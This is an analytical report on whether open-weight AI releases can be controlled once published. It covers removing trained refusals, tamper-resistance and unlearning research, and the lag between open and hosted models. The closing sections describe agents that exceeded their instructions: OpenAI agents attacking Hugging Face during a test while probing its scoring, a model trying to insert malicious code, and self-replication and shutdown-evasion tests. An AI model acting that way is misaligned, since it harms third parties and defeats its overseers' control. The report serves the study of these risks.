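Microsoft had a stronger reason to act in 2025. On 25 August it released VibeVoice, which turns text into long, realistic speech recordings. On 5 September it removed the text-to-speech code because it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The project's page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), warns that such speech could be used for impersonation and fraud. Microsoft also disabled the online demonstration, but the page still links to the weights of one text-to-speech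 version. Other people kept the code, and AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* is a public copy of the model family with that code restored. Microsoft had made a similar attempt with DialoGPT, the chatbot that Shevlane discussed, and users got round it in the same way.

These cases probably exaggerate how often removal fails, because journalists are unlikely to report on an obscure model that its developer deleted before anyone copied it. But advocates of caution worry about models that many people want, and a few hours were enough for people to copy WizardLM 2.

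Platforms can remove models too, including versions that other people have modified. Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in early October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker advertised for offensive cyberattacks. Other models with similar descriptions stayed up, and the company did not answer his questions about why. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed.

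Hugging Face could delete far more of the models whose refusals have been removed. It would first have to decide which ones break its rules, since a model without refusals was not necessarily built for crime. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from making such models available to everyone on a mass scale. Thorough deletion would therefore mainly stop people who don't know how to remove the safeguards themselves.

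### What licences, hosts and export rules still reach

A developer can enforce a licence only against people it can identify and sue. If a company breaks the terms, the developer may be able to end that company's right to use the model, and a business with lawyers and customers will usually comply. A developer gives up most of that power by choosing a permissive licence. Microsoft released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the work, so AEmotion Studio could republish it without breaking its terms. Stricter terms also get lost as people modify and repost models. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that derivatives do not reliably carry over the original's use restrictions.

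Hosting companies are easier for governments to reach than private users, as NTIA noted in 2024. Most businesses would rather pay a provider than run a large model themselves, so a government that persuades the main providers to drop a model can end much of its commercial use within days. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration was considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to a Lawfare article. Such an order would mainly stop legitimate customers, and Amodei made the same objection to a ban on business use.

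The administration was also considering putting Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. That could hurt Moonshot's later models but would not remove existing copies of Kimi. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was apparently weighing export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Such restrictions could stop a model from being released but would not withdraw those already published.

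Another weakness of export rules is that developers in other countries can offer substitutes. On 13 June 2026, the day after the order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised it as something any business could download and run anywhere. A Lawfare article called this the market's reply. Z.ai must have prepared the release earlier, so the order did not cause it, but customers who had just lost a hosted model had an obvious reason to be interested. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open-source models would be porous and could damage American influence, and that governments should assess each model's risk and choose a suitable form of release.

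### Large models need a host, small ones do not

The hardware a model needs limits who can run it. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An Nvidia H100 processor holds 80 gigabytes, so holding the weights takes at least 25 of them. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $27,000 in 2025, which makes the total about $675,000. Rounding each weight to one byte roughly halves that cost. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and retraining these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

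That makes large hosts a point of control, since a company that sells access to a named model knows which model it is running and can drop it. The serious gap is companies that rent out bare processors, which often don't know what their customers run on them. A customer can rent 25 processors for an afternoon at a tiny fraction of the purchase price. To close the gap, governments would have to make cloud companies check who their customers are and watch for certain kinds of use. Tse and colleagues list such checks, at distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models, among the main controls left after release.

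This control has almost no effect on small models. The Centre for Future Generations found that among the ten most downloaded open text models on Hugging Face, some were about 400 times larger than others. If the largest had a trillion weights, a model one four-hundredth the size would take up about 5 gigabytes and run on a laptop. Small models can do less, so the hardware limit works best for the most capable models. But it weakens every year as processors get cheaper and people fit the same ability into fewer weights.

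### How released models age

A released model can lose its importance without anyone withdrawing it, if people move to something better. Download figures are a poor guide to how fast this happens because they never fall and include copies that nobody has opened for years. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion cumulative downloads on Hugging Face by January 2026 and that developers had built 113,000 variations on them.

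Weak evidence suggests that people who want models without safeguards also prefer recent ones. Several of the modified models that Stokel-Walker describes come from GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 and DeepSeek V4.1, all recent at the time. This fits the expectation that attackers too want the best tool they can get, but a journalist looking for alarming examples would naturally pick recent models.

Open models become obsolete more slowly when their successors are closed, as Alibaba's video models show. Alibaba published the weights of WAN 2.1 and 2.2, which together had more than 30 million downloads, but offered version 2.5 and its successors only through its own service. According to Jordamøn, users of Civitai, a site for sharing image and video models, have kept adapting the older open versions. People switch from an open model to a better one only if they accept the better model's terms. Someone who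 wants no monitoring will keep using the old weights until new ones are released, however good the hosted alternatives become.

If developers stop releasing the weights of their newest models, no stronger open model will replace the last one released, so it stays useful for longer. A late restriction therefore makes the permanence of earlier releases matter more, though it still prevents the greater harm that a stronger open model might have done.

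Of these controls, only pressure on hosts and platforms comes close to partly reversing a release. It can quickly take a very large model away from most ordinary users and companies. Licences reinforce it among people who obey them. Export rules mostly affect later releases. A model adds less risk as it ages, but nobody can order that to happen. None of these controls stops a capable attacker who already has the weights and can get the hardware to run them.

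### Why trained refusals do not last

Developers usually try to keep released copies of a model safe by training it, near the end of its development, to refuse dangerous requests. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that this restricts what a model outputs but leaves the underlying ability. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused, and that disabling this part made models far more willing to answer. Further training can have the same effect. Models with their refusals removed are commonly called "abliterated", and in October 2026 CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that a search for the word on Hugging Face returned more than 8,000 models.

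GLM-5.3 was a fair test because its developer, Z.ai, had been careful. Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, according to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the company. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic, a competitor, tested the published model in September 2026 and found that it wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, Anthropic found that the model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. The staged release gave defenders some warning, but it could not make the refusals harder to remove.

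Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with a developer's resources. They note that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and repost it for people who could not have done so themselves. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards exposes more dangerous ability in larger models than in smaller ones.

Refusals still have some use after release because they prevent accidents and put off people who won't look for a modified copy. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, therefore went too far when he told CBS News that an open model's safeguards are "effectively meaningless". But Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary training on harmless data weakened a model's safety behaviour, so a business that adapts a model to its own documents may lose protections it wanted to keep.

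Outsiders who find a weakness in a released model have no good way to get it fixed. Mindgard, a company that sells protection for AI systems, spent a week in September 2026 bypassing the restrictions on an open-weight Kimi model, then reported its findings to the developer, Moonshot. Mindgard had received no reply when CBS News published its account. Even a quick fix would not have reached the copies already downloaded.

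### Training a model to resist tampering

Several groups have tried to make safeguards that are much harder to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model against simulated attempts to retrain it, adjusting its weights so that the attempts would fail. The goal is for removing a safeguard to take resources closer to those needed to train a new model than to those needed for a short session of further training.

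In December 2024, Qi and colleagues argued in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that the tests researchers used could make safeguards look more durable than they were. More testing is unlikely to fully solve this problem, because attackers have years to find attacks that the developer did not think to test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* described tamper resistance as promising but difficult to achieve robustly. Tse and colleagues now write that a few steps of further training can often defeat current methods.

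Unlearning, which changes a finished model so that it no longer shows some dangerous knowledge, has had similar trouble. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which researchers recovered the knowledge by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples, which suggests that unlearning had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

Even if unlearning worked perfectly, users could teach a published model the forbidden skill afterwards. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026) proposes preparing a model before release so that it resists learning a chosen subject while staying good at everything else, and calls this setting largely unexplored. This is the right goal for open weights, but after the experience of 2024, a claim to have reached it is credible only after other groups have attacked the model for some time without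 success.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, tested this on open-weight models. Models trained on filtered data resisted malicious retraining far better than models patched after training, and they did as well on unrelated tasks. Tse and colleagues, who draw on this and two other studies, call filtering one of the most durable defences available.

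Filtering training data has limits that matter more for agents than for chatbots. A filtered model can still use the knowledge it lacks if someone supplies it, for example by letting the model search the web or read a folder of papers. Researchers also don't know which training texts produce which abilities, so a developer may remove too little or too much. Relearning also remains possible, and Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with enough data and computing power to restore part of the missing ability.

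Filtering also takes a lot of compute when a developer wants several versions of a model, such as a full one for vetted laboratories and a restricted one for everyone else, because each version needs its own training run. Roland and colleagues, mostly from the company AE Studio and with two researchers from Anthropic, developed a method that needs only one. They add a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the shared core learns from only a fraction of them. The developer can then delete the module. The same training run can produce versions with any combination of the subjects, and for five versions it took a fifth as much compute as filtering.

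The measure of success was a compute ratio. A score of 1 means that the model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.6 means that it does only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. The developer wants high scores on subjects the model should keep and low scores on subjects it should lose.

| What the researchers measured | Modular training | Data filtering |
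|---|---|---|
| General ability (model trained on children's stories) | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Story topics the model should keep | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| One story topic the model should lose | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Virology and other sensitive subjects it should lose, with only half the data labelled | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The last row is the most useful in practice, because nobody can correctly label every document on the internet. If a virology paper is unlabelled, filtering misses it and the whole model learns from it. With modules, what the model learns from that paper tends to collect in the virology module, which the developer then deletes.

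A score of 0.6 is far from 0. Roland and colleagues suggest that much of that score comes from general knowledge of language, which helps a model predict any text, and in their experiments the scores for lost subjects fell as models grew. Their largest model had only 5 billion weights, and they ran the largest sizes just once. They tested resistance to retraining with about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the length of a few novels. They say this represents an attacker with limited means. They did not test how the usual later stages of training, which turn a raw model into an assistant, would affect the separation.

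The method suits open release well in principle. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the sensitive modules before publishing the weights. The developer could sell the full version to approved customers from its own servers, so it would not have to choose between a weaker product and an unsafe release. Amodei cited this research in Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights. A company that published a stripped version could still add modules later.

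### Marking the weights

Some tools are meant to track copies of a released model as they spread. A developer can put a watermark in the weights that others can detect even after some modification, and researchers can compare two models to infer whether one descends from the other. Tse and colleagues describe both methods and proposals for a searchable map of public models and their relatives. They say that people can defeat both methods with some effort.

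Such tools would help most with enforcing controls on hosts and platforms. OctoAI disclosed what it was running when it renamed WizardLM 2, but another host could rename a withdrawn model without saying so. A platform that can tell when an upload descends from a withdrawn or dangerous model doesn't have to rely on the uploader's description. Investigators who recover an attacker's copy could also learn which model was used, but that would not identify the attacker, because thousands of people may have the same file.

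A related idea is to mark a model's output so that people can recognise machine-made text or speech. Marking is a much weaker safeguard for open weights than for hosted models, since someone running the model privately can remove the marking or train it away.

Encrypting the weights could in theory let a developer withdraw a released model by no longer supplying the key, though Shevlane doubted this approach in 2022. Tse and colleagues say that no one has demonstrated such schemes with the largest models. Encryption would also take away the independence from developers that Zuckerberg advertised to users in 2024, so the developers most committed to openness have little reason to adopt it.

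### Which abilities a developer can leave out

Filtering works best on specialised knowledge found in a small, recognisable body of text. For example, Roland and colleagues could collect virus research from a library of biomedical papers, and the sensitive subjects together made up about 1% of their data. A company can publish a model that writes letters and programs well but knows little about altering a virus. Filtering therefore offers the most protection in biology, where the permanence of a release is most worrying and patches are least effective.

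The ability to help with cyberattacks is harder to remove. A model that understands how programs work can look for mistakes in them, and removing that understanding would ruin it as a programming assistant. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their subjects, but they measured how well the model predicted research papers on it. A model could do badly at that and still be good at breaking into computers, because much of the skill comes from ordinary code. The researchers list this overlap between wanted and unwanted abilities as the first limitation of their method and say that a clean separation may be impossible.

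The problem is greatest for the general abilities that make an AI agent useful, such as planning, using tools, recovering from errors and working towards a goal for hours. No particular set of documents teaches these skills, and customers want them more than almost anything else a model can do. An agent that misbehaves, or that someone sets to a harmful task, uses the same skills as one that books travel or repairs software. A developer can try to train an agent to behave well, but the results of that training, like the model's refusals, are stored in the weights, and anyone with a copy can change them.

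## Whether warning would come in time to act

Even if nobody can recall a released model or reliably make it safe, governments can wait for the first harm and then respond. That works only if the first harm is small, people notice it and trace it to open weights, and the response still helps once the weights are public.

### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander argued for waiting in an August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. He doubts that open-weight AI can last in the long run, but he would not spend effort on banning it now. He thinks the attacks of 11 September, Covid and the Hugging Face incident show that the public hates preparing for a threat and then demands drastic action once it strikes. He would therefore campaign for early action only where waiting for the first "foreshock" would be too late.

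He thinks hacking doesn't meet that test. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage, but governments would ban open weights long before the internet collapsed. Bioterrorism worries him more, but he points out that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero, and that classic agents such as anthrax are hard to use on a large scale. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective. An anthrax mailing might then kill two people instead of one, and he expects two deaths to be enough for a ban.

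Alexander makes an exception for AI takeover. An AI capable of seizing control would hide its intentions until it was ready, so no small incident would come first. The research needed to prevent a takeover could also take years. But he thinks open weights add little to this danger, because hosted models are about six months ahead of open ones. If the hosted models are aligned, meaning they reliably act as people intend, they could spend those months warning people and preparing. He also says that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so the lead helps only if someone finds out in time.

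He raises the strongest counterargument himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no attempted attack between when AI doubles an attack's effect and when it multiplies that effect by 1,000. He replies that attempts will probably become more frequent as they become deadlier, and that hacking alone should get people's attention.

A rough calculation shows how much the chance of a timely warning depends on how fast AI's help to attackers grows. Suppose this help doubles every four months. Going from 2-fold to 1,000-fold help then takes about nine doublings, or 36 months. If a ban takes three months to come into force, the first attempted attack has to happen within 33 months to give warning in time. If attempts come at random, one every two years on average, the chance that none comes in that time is e^(−0.5 × 2.75), or about 25%. The table gives this chance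 for other invented assumptions.

| Time from 2-fold to 1,000-fold help | One attempt every two years | One attempt a year |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 25% | 6% |
| 12 months | 69% | 47% |

More frequent attempts help a great deal if progress is slow and much less if it is fast. The calculation also counts a ban as a success if it comes before the 1,000-fold point, which is too generous because nobody can withdraw the weights. In the slow case, if the first attack came after two years and the ban took effect three months later, people would already have models that made attacks more than 200 times as effective, and they would keep them after the ban. Alexander does not discuss these remaining copies.

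His other hope is that hacking will bring a ban sooner. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was spectacular, yet in August the White House exempted open-weight models from its testing programme. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) says that in late summer Washington "debated a ban and declined it". This is not a fair test of his prediction, because the attacking models were hosted and the damage was far less than billions of dollars.

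Waiting may also make a ban harder to pass, because every company that switches to open-weight models would have something to lose. According to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, the online bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, and nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies plan to use more such models over the next year.

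### How far open models trail

The open-closed lag is the time the best open-weight models take to match the best hosted ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average.

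Epoch's rule for "not significantly better" is generous to open models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model to have a higher score, the lag grew to six months.

The true lag may be longer. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones, and that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it describes its data as imperfect.

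Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of task that a model can complete half the time. In Mozilla's figures, that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla campaigns for open AI and calls its calculation a simplified reproduction. Epoch's estimate of the gap has instead grown, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four.

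In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyberattacks. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding and exploiting flaws, and on simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of these networks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

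Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as hosted models from four months earlier, but on the simulated networks it only matched a model almost seven months older. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan.

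Estimates of the lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, differ. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's cyber index, while The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* cites a US government estimate of about four months. On a benchmark of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A single number for the lag therefore doesn't show the large differences between skills, and anyone planning a defence should prepare for the shorter estimates.

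### What people can still change, month by month

Suppose a dangerous ability appears in a hosted model in month 0 and in open weights in month 4, and the first incident comes in month 6. Suppose also that a government bans further releases and the ban takes three months to come into force, which would be quick.

| Month | Event | What people can still change | What they cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
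| 0 | A provider offers a hosted model with the ability | The provider can restrict, repair or withdraw it. Defenders can start fixing the systems it could attack, and governments can set conditions for open releases | Other developers know the ability is achievable |
| 4 | Another developer publishes weights with the same ability | Until that day, the developer can delay, alter or cancel the release. Afterwards, governments can press hosting companies to drop the model | The copies, and what people do with them in private |
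| 6 | The first incident | Defenders can repair the weakness the attacker used, and governments can start work on a ban | The copies from month 4, and any stronger ones published since |
| 9 | The ban takes effect | Later releases | All weights already public, including any as strong as the hosted models of month 5 |

The last row would be the same with a different lag. With the four-month lag, open models in month 9 match the hosted models of month 5. If open models trailed by ten months, the weights would appear in month 10, the incident would come in month 12 and the ban in month 15, when open models would again match the hosted models of month 5. A longer lag postpones the first incident and the ban equally, so it helps only if people use the extra months to strengthen their defences or to agree in advance on a ban that can take effect sooner. NTIA's monitoring programme rested on the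 same idea.

In this example, waiting therefore works only if hosted models take more than five months to get from an ability that causes a small harm to one that causes an intolerable one. They may take less time than that. AISI reports that two hosted models of April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began.

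In 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. By late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic that comparable models had "now arrived". On Anthropic's test of writing working exploits, Mythos succeeded in 14% of attempts and GLM-5.3 in 12%, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic sells competing models, but the US government's testing centre, CAISI, also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. CAISI published that finding on 17 September, after the weights had become public.

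Testers can move faster when a developer hosts a model before releasing its weights. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 on its own servers from 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. While the release was still pending, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model performed well below the newest leading models on cyber tasks.

### Using the lead, and noticing the harm

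AISI calls the lag "preparation time", but defenders who find a flaw still have to get the repair to everyone affected. Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in Firefox, normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix because some users update slowly, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Attackers can also learn from the fix itself. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that were public but had not yet reached Firefox users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Organisations that are slow to install updates therefore gain less from a lead of four or five months than its length suggests.

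The timeline also assumes that someone recognises the incident in month 6 for what it is. In September 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News points out that Anthropic could ban and report the accounts partly because Claude runs on the company's servers. If those people had used a downloaded model, the first sign might have been an attack.

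Hacking is already so common that it is hard to notice when attacks are rising because of a particular model. Alexander observes that hundreds of people are victims of hacking every day, which he takes as a reason not to panic over a few more. An investigator who finds stolen data may never learn whether the thief used an open-weight model, a hosted one or no AI at all. The earliest warning available may come from providers who catch misuse on their own servers, and they can give it before comparable weights are public.

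### Open models on the defenders' side

Waiting has drawbacks, but so would an early ban, because defenders use open models too. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, reported that Hugging Face turned to the open model GLM-5.2 in July 2026 after closed models refused to help it analyse the attack on its systems. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had published GLM-5.2 only five weeks earlier. A ban on Chinese open weights in early June would have deprived Hugging Face of the model it relied on.

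GLM-5.2 trailed the best hosted models, so the incident is also evidence that defenders don't always need the strongest one.

SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) relays Z.ai's report that its model found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. Some were about 40 years old. These are the company's own counts, and finding a flaw does not repair it. At the developers' listed prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Such prices would let a small organisation test its own network often and a criminal attack many networks.

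Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, claims that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different defenders. Hugging Face had engineers who could use an open model during an attack, while a hospital has to wait for suppliers to repair its software and for staff to install the updates. Publishing a model gives the gang and the hospital access on the same day, but the gang can probably use it sooner.

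## What permanence means for autonomous agents that keep running

Most of the argument over open weights concerns people who misuse a model, but an agent can also do harm that nobody asked for. A persistent autonomous agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools and memory and keeps acting without a person directing each step. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026) describes six that ran for two weeks on a live chat server. They had email accounts, persistent files, unrestricted command-line access, and instructions to help any researcher who asked. Twenty researchers tested them, some with ordinary requests and others by looking for weaknesses, and found ten vulnerabilities.

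Toh and Jain rank this kind of autonomy on a five-level scale, from systems that only answer prompts to systems that can acquire resources, start more agents, or change how and where they run. They would move a system at either of the top two levels towards their strictest tier even if its other abilities are modest, because autonomy multiplies the consequences of a single malfunction. When a model's weights are published, whoever downloads it decides which level it operates at.

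### Four things an agent needs

An agent needs weights, software and computing power. The software consists of the tools the agent can use, its stored memory, and the loop that feeds the model its latest results. The agent also needs money for computing power, unless it runs on a machine that somebody else pays for.

| Need | Agent that uses a hosted model | Agent that runs downloaded weights | Who can still cut it off |
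|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider keeps them on its servers | The agent's machine holds a copy | For hosted models, the provider; for public weights, nobody |
| Software | A small set of files on almost any computer | The same | Whoever controls that computer, for that copy |
| Computing power | The provider supplies most of it | A private machine or rented processors | The machine's owner or the cloud company |
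| Money | Someone pays the provider for each use | Someone pays for rent or electricity | Banks, payment companies and whoever pays the bill |

An agent built on a hosted model could copy itself to another computer fairly easily, because its software and memory are small. Both copies would still send their requests to the same provider, which could stop them by closing the accounts they use. An agent that also copies its model's weights has to move a much larger file and find a machine able to run it. That is harder, but once it has succeeded, no model provider can stop both copies.

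An agent's running cost depends on the size of its model. A model with a trillion weights needs at least 25 of Nvidia's H100 processors. If each rented for $2 an hour (an invented price), the agent would cost $50 an hour, or $36,000 for a continuous month, and it would stop running when the payments stopped. A small model on a laptop costs only a little electricity, but it can do much less.

### What public weights change

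When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, every agent that depended on the model lost access to it. A developer cannot cut off an agent running on downloaded weights in this way, though the agent's operator or the owner of the machine can still stop it.

The developer also cannot correct how existing copies behave. This matters a great deal when the holder has stopped paying attention, as is normal with an agent that someone set up and left running. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found the August version of V4 Pro substantially safer than the April one, but an agent on the April weights keeps the April behaviour until somebody replaces the weights.

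A stopped agent can also be restarted, because ending a program doesn't delete its files. Someone who has the weights, the software and the stored memory can resume it where it stopped. Usually only the memory is unique. If investigators seized a machine and destroyed the memory, they would end that particular agent, along with its contacts and unfinished plans. People could still start another agent with the same skills, because the weights would remain available elsewhere.

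Finally, an agent can improve even if its weights never change. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared models running on basic agent software with models running on the best software from outside developers. On a benchmark of programming tasks, the better software raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024. The newest models with basic software had usually done worse than the previous generation with the best software. The gap between basic and best software shrank in later tests, but AISI could not tell whether good software had stopped mattering or the benchmark had become too easy.

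Better software also makes an agent cheaper to run. On one set of cyberattack tasks, AISI reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text processing that its unoptimised software needed. If the trillion-weight agent saved the same proportion, a month of its work would cost about $4,700 instead of $36,000. A developer's tests before release therefore give only a provisional estimate of what an agent built on the model will be able to do and how much money it will need to keep running. These gains are limited, because software can only draw out abilities that the weights contain or that outside tools supply.

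### How OpenAI contained its agents in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face shows what a company can do when it runs the agents itself. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

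Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. OpenAI could do this because it ran the agents and their weights were not public. METR could also study records of what the agents had done and written to one another.

OpenAI's holding the weights did not prevent the attack, and the company did not discover it until a week after it ended. But from then on, one company could act on all the agents. If many people had been running the same agents from published weights, Hugging Face could still have repaired its own systems and asked cloud companies to act, but no one could have stopped 700 agents at once. The agents' messages would also have been scattered over machines whose owners might not have known, or cared, what the agents were doing.

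Hosted agents went beyond their instructions in other tests that summer. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reported that AISI had reviewed 122 runs of seven models in its cyber evaluations and found 19 out-of-scope actions, spread over 10 of the runs (about 8%). In the most serious incident, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive, with internet access and without the providers' filters against cyber misuse. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how hosted models behave for ordinary customers, but it is more relevant to downloaded models, which come without a provider's filters and which anyone can connect to the internet.

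### Tests of self-replication

To keep running without its operator, an agent would have to meet its own needs. In 2024 METR analysed "rogue replication", in which agents acquire money and computing power, run more copies of themselves and avoid shutdown. METR found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents, but it was reasoning about future systems. The scenario begins with a model outside its developer's control. A hosted model would have to be stolen for this to happen, whereas publishing a model's weights makes them available to everyone.

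AISI measures some of the other steps with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations. In one, the agent must pass a financial service's identity checks, and in another it must buy computing power from a cloud company. On the 11 evaluations AISI tracked over time, the best model's success rate was below 5% in early 2023, and two hosted models had exceeded 60% by summer 2025. AISI also reported the best score by any model in each of four areas in the third quarter of 2025.

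| Area | Best score |
|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | 80% |
| Obtaining computing power | 84% |
| Copying itself onto that computing power | 46% |
| Keeping its access to it | 70% |

An agent in the real world would have to complete all four steps in sequence. If one agent had the best score in every area, and each score were its chance of completing that step, it would succeed about 22% of the time (0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70). This estimate is rough because the scores average over several tasks and may come from different models. It is also too high for real conditions, because the tasks are simplified and the agent would have to avoid detection throughout. Publishing weights removes the first step, which raises the estimate to 27% if the other three are unchanged. In this example, public weights help the agent less than an improvement in copying itself would.

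AISI judged in December 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in replicating themselves in real-world conditions, and it had no evidence that any had tried to without prompting. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute warns that even a perfect RepliBench score would not show that a model could replicate itself or would try to. AISI's figures are more than a year old, and agents have become much more capable since.

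In a more recent experiment, Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, instructed agents to break into a series of computers and start working copies of a model there. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded about 5% of the time, and Opus 4.6, released less than a year later, succeeded 81% of the time. Open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen copied their own weights to the new machine. Claude and OpenAI's GPT models cannot access their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen instead.

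This substitution is the part of the experiment most relevant to the open-weights debate, because a hosted agent could use published weights to start something its own provider cannot stop. When Claude succeeded, the agent it left on the other machine was Qwen. Anthropic could have closed the account of the Claude agent that began the process, but it had no control over the copies. The copies would have had only Qwen's abilities, so they would probably have been worse than Claude at spreading further.

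Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that Palisade deliberately made the computers in its experiment vulnerable. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, compared many such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, thinks the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes both men. Both may be right, because Ladish is extrapolating from a steep rise in ability, while O'Reilly is judging what the agents of 2026 could do to a defended network.

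Palisade also tested only what agents can do when told to. Experts who spoke to Live Science worried more about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about an AI getting out of control on its own. But a criminal could lose control of such an agent, and it would still have its weights.

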